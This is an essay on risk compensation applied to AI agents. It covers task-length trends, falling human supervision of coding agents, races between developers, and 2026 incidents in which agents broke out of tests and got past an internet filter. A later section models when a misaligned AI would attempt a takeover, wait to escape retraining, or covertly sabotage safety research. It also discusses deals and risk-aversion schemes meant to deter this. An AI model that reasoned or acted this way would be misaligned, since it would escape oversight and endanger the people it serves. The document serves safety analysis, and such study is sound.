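METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that METR found recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a deployer who held the failure rate constant would be assigning tasks about ten times as long after a year. But the models still fell short of people on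 work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

Real work also seems to be much harder for AI systems than these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam compares the task lengths AI can handle on benchmarks with figures from inside Google and OpenAI. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 41 and 33 times as great, respectively. A deployer who set tasks by the benchmark figures would overestimate the AI, much as a driver might overestimate what a skid course has taught.

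OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain from better agents would be lost if researchers gave them longer tasks. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher who kept to the shorter tasks would therefore have seen the failure rate fall from 77% to 54%. One who moved up to the longer tasks would have seen it fall only to 65%, losing about half of the improvement.

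Changing the kind of task can matter more than changing its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. If a team was pleased with an agent's monitoring and gave it that coding work, its failure rate would rise from about one in five to three in four.

### Less supervision

Records of use show what deployers choose to do with the capability that time horizons measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its researchers timed each stretch of work from when Claude started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one stretch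 in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

These times rose smoothly across model releases. If users had only been responding to better models, the times should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product also improved. After mid-January the longest stretches became somewhat shorter, as the number of users doubled and people came back from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

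Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more independence than users give them. Part of its evidence is that Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the longest stretches in real use last about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures measure different things, since the first is the time a person would need and the second is the time the model spends running, which may be short because it works fast.

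Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

Whether switching from approving every step to watching and interrupting is riskier depends on how many harmful actions each method catches. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions in a long project. A user who approves every step catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. A user who watches and interrupts catches only 40%, so 6 get through. The agent would have to attempt two thirds fewer harmful actions for the second user to be as safe as the first. But if approving hundreds of routine steps has made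 the first user careless, watching may catch as many harmful actions or more.

An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something that nobody can undo, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic from checking the underlying records by hand.

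People were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If caution about failure were the only influence, people would be more involved in the complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who approve steps less often, probably bring the harder tasks. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so some of the checking moved from the user to the model.

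Less supervision can also be a sensible response to better work, because there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. An offset would show up as mistakes in the finished product, which these figures do not measure.

### More work

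In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer got into the company's products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month before the target and 44.3 at the end, 2.09 times as many. The company's total rose 3.1 times.

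The share of changes that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, a developer made 1.8 times as many changes as before. At a constant revert rate, the developer would also have made 1.8 times as many reverts, but the estimated increase was to 1.4 times.

On these estimates, the company made 80% more changes and the revert rate fell by about a fifth, so the number of reverts rose by about 40%. Had the volume of work stayed the same, reverts would have fallen by about a fifth, so the offset was roughly 300%. The extra changes may still have been worth the extra reverts. The estimates are uncertain, though. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, starting to use AI raised changes by about 15% and reverts by about 6%, and the increase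 in reverts was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The company raised its output because AI had made code easier to write, not because code had become safer, so it doesn't fit the usual account of risk compensation. The case shows that the number of failures can rise while the failure rate stays flat or falls, but not that people took more risk because they felt safer.

Reverts also reflect only the mistakes that someone noticed, and people were checking changes less. Human review fell from 89% of changes to 68%, and reviews with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Because the total number of changes tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

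He and colleagues looked for hidden damage by checking what developers did in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which suggests they were busier but not cleaning up more. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than changes in general, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and leave open whether slower damage is building up.

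*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a broader sample of software projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes per quarter, and its evidence on review is more mixed. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the rates are weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a small number of prolific contributors. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those that people wrote.

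The amount of work given to AI is growing quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. When use grows this fast, even a large fall in the failure rate may not reduce total failures.

### Competition between developers

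A company that makes self-driving cars decides both how well the system drives and where customers can use it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) distinguishes these decisions. The company can invest in improving the system. It can also get more out of the existing system by allowing it on city streets as well as highways, but this makes the same level of safety more expensive.

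Suppose a self-driving car has a serious crash once every 10 million miles on highways and once every 2 million miles in cities, and the company allows it only on highways. An improvement then makes crashes five times rarer everywhere. If the company then allows the car in cities, customers there will have a serious crash once every 10 million miles, the same rate highway customers had before the improvement. This is true even if the car drives no more aggressively than before.

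Most of the paper concerns companies racing to develop AI. Each buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them. Safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises, and a number, *θ*, measures how much harder. When *θ* is 2, a 1% rise in performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by about 2% unless the company spends more on safety.

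Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and a company with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its spending on both. Its chance falls to about 86% if *θ* is 2 but rises to about 91% if *θ* is 0.5. When companies are identical, the paper finds that cheaper computing power makes everyone less safe in this example whenever *θ* is above 1. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely.

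Risk compensation enters the model through companies' beliefs. A company that thinks safety is cheap to achieve sees less need to spend on it, so a breakthrough that made safety look easier could lead to lower spending. The model also lets a company escape the race if it gets computing power so cheaply that no rival can keep up, because it can then put its effort into safety. A smaller advantage can make things worse. The escape depends on the assumption that the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance were worth more in itself, a company far ahead would still have a reason to keep improving it.

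Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach similar conclusions with another model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. As the number of companies grows, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Companies may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad on balance, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. But if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too.

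One critic of Trammell's argument pointed out that making AI safer can speed companies up only if safety concerns are holding them back. If they already develop AI as fast as they can, the whole safety gain remains. Trammell agreed, since he did not think safety concerns were holding AI laboratories back much yet. He also distinguished risk compensation from "crowding out", in which a company does less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more. Even a company that already develops AI as fast as it can could do this.

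### The pauses of 2026

Security incidents in the summer of 2026 gave AI companies a reason to be more cautious. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

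On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use involving tools for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

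The companies became more careful when the danger became visible, as Swedish drivers did when their country switched to driving on the right. This weakens the objection that AI companies have no restraint to relax. OpenAI has also made resuming conditional on safeguards, so better safeguards would let it return sooner to training its most capable models. That would be a deliberate form of risk compensation, and its effect on safety would depend on whether the safeguards worked as well as OpenAI believed.

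The pauses were not the only sign of caution. OpenAI's researchers spent 77% more working time on safety and alignment in September than in January, the largest absolute increase in any of the company's main research areas. The growth came from both new hires and transfers, and it sped up after the Hugging Face attack. The companies' motives are harder to establish, because publicity, customers and the prospect of regulation also push them toward caution after an incident.

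Progress sped up despite the pauses. Researchers from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. The company's chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down.

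These figures are very uncertain, and outsiders cannot easily verify them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The estimate also rests on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. If it is roughly right, Anthropic became more careful about particular training environments and tests while its models improved faster overall.

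## What the analogy implies for ambitious plans that can fail

If models keep improving at this pace, people will soon give them larger aims, and some of those aims will meet opposition. A planner might bid for a company against a rival, or defend a network against attackers who keep changing their methods. A planner whose goals differ from its developers' might even try to take power from them. A more capable planner would foresee more of the small difficulties that Clausewitz called friction, but a bolder plan also involves more of them.

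### Whether friction grows with reach

A planner's model of the world is most reliable in conditions like those it learned from, and ambitious plans lead into unfamiliar ones. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of ruining the plan in familiar conditions and a 1% chance in unfamiliar ones, but the planner uses 0.1% for every step. It estimates that a hundred-step plan has about a 90% chance of success. If 20 of the steps are in unfamiliar conditions, the actual chance is about 75%, and if 60 are, it is about 53%.

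Searching for the best plan makes the overconfidence worse. Suppose a planner compares 20 unfamiliar plans that would be equally valuable if they succeeded, and each has a true 50% chance of success. If its estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points either way, the highest of the 20 will average about 69%. For 20 equally good but familiar plans, with estimates typically off by only 2 points, the highest would average about 54%. The planner will therefore tend to choose an unfamiliar plan even though it is no better. The error grows if the planner searches more widely without improving its model. The highest of 1,000 estimates for unfamiliar plans would average about 82%.

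Only experience can correct these estimates, and a planner gets less of it on larger undertakings. A planner would need roughly 40 attempts to tell a 76% success rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence. A coding agent can make that many in a day, but a planner whose projects each last a year may never make them. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how well language models know their own abilities, reports that small models tend to be overconfident on all kinds of tasks and larger models on difficult ones, which are the kind a bolder planner would move on to. It lists training data that rarely includes failures as one cause.

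Unlike bad weather, an opponent can study a plan and attack its weakest step, and a larger aim usually threatens more people who might resist it. But this doesn't necessarily make a planner fail more often. Suppose each increase in ambition adds more risk of failure than the last, so that success follows a Weibull curve with a shape of 2 instead of 1. A planner that loses nothing by failing then does best with a plan that succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 37% for a shape of 1. A planner that foresees opposition attempts less, so only unforeseen opposition makes it fail more often.

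A planner can also meet many surprises and still succeed if it makes a new plan after each one. Clausewitz's traveller could still arrive, only late. Friction then makes the plan slower and more expensive, and a more capable planner should be better at finding a way round each difficulty. Friction does the most harm to plans with irreversible steps, because a planner that discovers its mistake after such a step cannot try another way.

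### What an equal failure rate hides

A planner can benefit from added capability even if the improvement doesn't show in its failure rate. In Trammell's model with a fallback value of 1, doubling a planner's capability from 4 to 8 lowers its success rate slightly, from 47% to 42%, but raises its boldness from 3 to 7. Over 100 attempts, the weaker planner gains about 142 units of value and the stronger one about 292.

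Suppose someone wants to stop a particular plan of boldness 3. The weaker planner would succeed at it 47% of the time and the stronger one 69% of the time. An opponent who judged the stronger planner by its overall record would underestimate the danger, because that record includes many failures at things the weaker planner would never have tried.

Failures may also do more harm to other people, as in Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering guides. Trammell's model omits this harm and treats every failure as equally bad for the planner. So even if the failure rate stays constant as plans become more ambitious, both the planner's successes and the accidents that affect others could grow.

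### When a planner waits and when it gambles

A planner's willingness to attempt a plan that will probably fail depends on what it would lose by failing. The table compares a planner that has nothing to lose with one that has a fallback value of 5.

| Capability | Nothing to lose: boldness and success rate | Fallback value of 5: boldness and success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 37% | Does nothing |
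| 6 | 6, 37% | 1, 85% |
| 10 | 10, 37% | 5, 61% |
| 20 | 20, 37% | 15, 47% |

The planner with much to lose starts with small, safe attempts, so a watchful developer would have some warning before it tried anything large. But some plans, such as a coup, can't be scaled down. Suppose the only available plan would add 15 units of value, and the fallback value is still 5. The planner should attempt it once its chance of success passes 25%, which happens when its capability reaches about 10.8. If capability grows gradually, the first attempt will come with about a 25% chance of success and will probably fail. If capability jumps from 10 to 30 between two versions, the first attempt will have a 61% chance.

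Researchers have debated when misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, would attempt ambitious plans that could fail. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that the classic case for fearing such systems assumes they could take over the world very easily and by many routes, so they could ignore the possibility of failure. An AI with a substantially lower chance of success would have to consider how bad a failed attempt would be and how much it would gain from success compared with its best harmless alternative. Carlsmith compares this with human ambition. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

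He also thinks a less powerful AI would be easier to restrain. If it could take over only by hacking data centres or lying to people, fairly crude training against those acts might be enough to stop it.

In the discussion that followed, one critic replied that the harmless alternative would be worth close to nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with human ones. Another thought that an AI might do better through trade and law even if takeover were easy. They disagree about how much the AI could get without a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0. If peaceful trade would bring it 90, it should attempt a takeover only when the chance of success is above 90%. If trade would bring it 1, the chance only has to be above 1%.

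An AI may also lose its alternative while it waits. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training could change a misaligned AI's goals, or its developers could replace it with another model. Either would end the AI's chance of getting what it currently wants. If it has a 5% chance of taking over this year and would have a 20% chance next year, it should wait only if its goals are more than 25% likely to survive until then. The essay concludes that the first serious attempt could come from a system much less capable than people usually imagine.

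Some readers of the essay doubted that an AI with poor odds would attempt takeover at all, since it could also negotiate or pursue its aims openly. They also disagreed about how rationally it would decide. One expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of success to reason well about whether to try. Another replied that a system good at modelling the world may still judge its own future goals poorly, so some systems would probably act too early and others wait too long. A third expected premature attempts, mainly from AIs that overrated their chances. If systems differ in how well they judge themselves, the earliest attempt will tend to come from one of the most overconfident, for the same reason that the highest of 20 estimates is usually too high.

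Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes an imaginary scenario, set in 2028, in which a misaligned model never attempts a takeover because it knows it has no reasonable chance of overpowering its developer. It does most of its work as asked, but sabotages safety research when it thinks nobody will notice. Its more capable successor later takes over. A planner that avoids a risky takeover attempt can therefore still do harm, and its developers may learn nothing from the absence of a failed attempt.

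Redwood Research proposes offering such an AI a deal in which the developer puts money into a foundation that serves the AI's interests, and the AI reveals its misalignment and stops its sabotage. In Trammell's terms, payment raises the fallback value, because an AI that rebels and fails would lose the payment. Redwood Research thinks the offer should appeal to a model with less than a 1% chance of rebelling successfully, since its successors will soon replace it and probably won't share its goals. The main obstacle is that the AI may not believe the developer will pay.

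### Making planners cautious on purpose

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it peaceful, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. The report therefore proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the last.

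In the paper's main example, $394 is worth about 98% as much to the AI as any larger fortune. A promise of $394 is enough to make the AI cooperate if it thinks it has a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and a 51% chance that people will keep their promise. Spread over time, that payment comes to about 10 cents a day. This kind of risk aversion works like a very low payoff ceiling, because a larger success brings the AI almost no further benefit. If the AI were certain to receive $800, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%.

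More risk aversion isn't always safer. An AI that is too risk-averse would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The scheme also fails with an AI that is almost certain of success, since people cannot make their promise more reliable than the AI's own chance of succeeding.

In *Risk averse AIs*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the proposal, one critic objected that risk aversion might only delay a takeover attempt until it was more likely to succeed. He also thought that failed long-shot attempts could benefit humanity, because people would take an actual attempt much more seriously than an AI's confession. One of the proposal's co-authors replied that an AI would need perhaps a 1% chance of success before it tried, which is a large risk to accept for the sake of a warning. He added that many failed attempts would look ambiguous, and that people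 could get useful safety work out of a cautious AI during the delay.

Both sides accept that more cautious AIs would mean fewer early failures. Deployers could then take more risks, which would be a form of risk compensation. A developer that sees no attempts may conclude that its models are safe and give them more freedom, although models waiting for better odds would also make no attempts. The critic also worried that if a model accepted a deal, developers might retrain until they had one that did not, and so select for a model with more dangerous motives.

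### How people and planners differ

Much of the evidence on risk compensation comes from drivers, whose circumstances differ from a planner's in at least five ways. The table lists the main effects of each.

| Difference | How it could help keep a safety gain | How it could lead to bolder action |
|---|---|---|
| A planner feels no danger | It has no taste for thrills | It feels no unease in strange conditions |
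| It can estimate probabilities explicitly | It can check its predictions against results | It can use even an improvement too small for a driver to notice |
| It has many copies and can rehearse | Copies can practise safely and share what they learn | They share the same mistakes, and losing one copy may cost the others little |
| Its failures often hurt other people | Developers can penalise it for harm to others | It ignores any harm its objective leaves out |
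| Training sets its objective | Developers can make failure costly | Training may reward finishing the task at any cost |

A planner's lack of fear matters most when conditions change. When Sweden switched to driving on the right, drivers became more careful before most of them had experienced an accident on the new side. A planner would do the same only if it recognised that its model was out of date and treated that as a reason for caution. Otherwise it would carry on as before, although it would also lack the false sense of security that Adams attributed to drivers.

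Better calibration would make a planner safer on ordinary tasks, because it would stop attempting what it cannot do, but more dangerous as an opponent, because it would waste fewer attempts and be detected less often. Barkan and colleagues note that a failed cyberattack can lead to detection, so an AI that can tell in advance which attacks will fail is more useful to a criminal. They think the current overconfidence of language models limits the danger from several kinds of misaligned behaviour.

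What a planner has to lose depends partly on how its copies are affected by one another's failures. In Forethought's analysis, the cost of paying AIs depends on whether each running copy cares about money that goes to the others. Similarly, if copies care about a shared goal, one can risk failure because the others can continue pursuing it. But if one copy's failed attempt would lead the developer to shut down or retrain all of them, they all have something to lose. Shared mistakes also matter more among copies than among drivers. If a bend looks safer than it is, some drivers will still go slowly out of habit, while a thousand copies of one planner may all take it too fast.

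Training can also set how bold a planner is without anyone intending it. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to decline questions, points out that one reward used in such training sets the same 50% threshold as Anthropic's net score. That threshold stays the same however serious a mistake would be in use. A driver who has learned to pull out at quiet junctions can still see a lorry coming, but the model needs to learn that some mistakes are more serious than others.

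### Experiments that would separate the views

Researchers have already run parts of the experiment this calls for. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each one. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents a contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half the time by the fifth contract, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its choices and kept earning about nothing.

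The penalty was always $1, so this experiment could not show whether models respond to the stakes. Studies that vary the penalty have had mixed results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty for mistakes was so high that they should have declined most questions. In the betting game in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models generally took fewer risks as each hand became more expensive to enter. Some played fewer hands, while others kept playing but bet less aggressively.

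*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several other tests. In one, leading models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose but still did not choose the best strategy. They chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected payoff in separate steps. In another, a single model trained to take account of a stated penalty responded only weakly to it, whereas models that were each trained for one penalty did well when that penalty was high. So a model may learn to be cautious without learning to adjust its caution to the penalty.

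None of these tests lets a model choose how ambitious to be. Researchers could design one that does by preparing tasks at many levels of difficulty. They would first assign every level to an older and a newer model to measure how often each succeeds, then let each model pick a level or decline. A model would earn points in proportion to difficulty when it succeeds and lose a fixed number when it fails. Suppose the older model picks one-hour tasks and succeeds at 70% of them. The newer model could complete 90% of the same tasks, but picks four-hour tasks and succeeds at 75%. Its success rate is 5 percentage points higher than the older model's instead of 20, so choosing harder tasks has offset 75% of the possible gain.

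Trammell's model makes exact predictions for such a test, because the penalty serves as the fallback value. The table gives the difficulty a well-calibrated planner would choose and how often it would succeed, for planners with capabilities of 10 and 20.

| Penalty for failure | Weaker, no ceiling | Stronger, no ceiling | Weaker, ceiling at 5 | Stronger, ceiling at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 37% | 20, 37% | 5, 61% | 5, 78% |
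| 5 | 5, 61% | 15, 47% | 5, 61% | 5, 78% |
| 10 | Declines | 10, 61% | Declines | 5, 78% |

If models behave like this, the third view is right about them, and the size of the offset depends on the penalty and the ceiling. If newer models keep choosing the same difficulty even when harder tasks offer much larger rewards, they keep their gains without taking the stakes into account. If they choose harder tasks and fail at a constant rate regardless of the penalty, training has probably given them a fixed threshold.

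Changing only the penalty would not distinguish Wilde's theory from Trammell's, because Wilde also expected people to take less risk when accidents had worse consequences. Capping the payoff would be a better test. If a planner has a target level of risk and cannot gain from harder tasks, it should look for another way to return to that target, such as checking its work less. In Trammell's model, the stronger planner has no reason to become careless, so it should fail less often. Researchers should therefore record how much each model checks its work as well as which tasks it chooses.

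Varying the feedback that models get would help distinguish deliberate boldness from misjudgement, which was not possible with Norway's crash records on skid training. Some models would learn the result of every attempt, some only the results of easy tasks, and some nothing. A model that switches to easier tasks once it knows how often it fails had misjudged its ability, while one that keeps choosing the same tasks accepts its failure rate. The models that get feedback only on easy tasks would be like a planner moving into conditions where its model is untested.

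Researchers could also vary who loses points when a plan fails, deducting them from the model in some runs and from a fictional customer in others. If the model chooses riskier plans when the customer loses the points, it resembles Peltzman's driver, who ignores the danger to pedestrians. As in the test with forbidden shortcuts, they should also run the same model with better and worse tools, so that only its capability changes.

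The hardest part would be applying the results to plans with very high stakes. A model may recognise a test, and points in an experiment may mean little to it. Its attitude to small risks can also differ from its attitude to large ones. Forethought describes an AI that looks nearly risk-neutral because it is almost indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, yet would give up a 50% chance of controlling the universe for a 51% chance of about $4 million. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious about low-stakes gambles and then tested whether the caution carried over to astronomically high stakes. Answering critics on LessWrong, a co-author of Forethought's proposal described results from small experiments of this kind as good but far from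 perfect.
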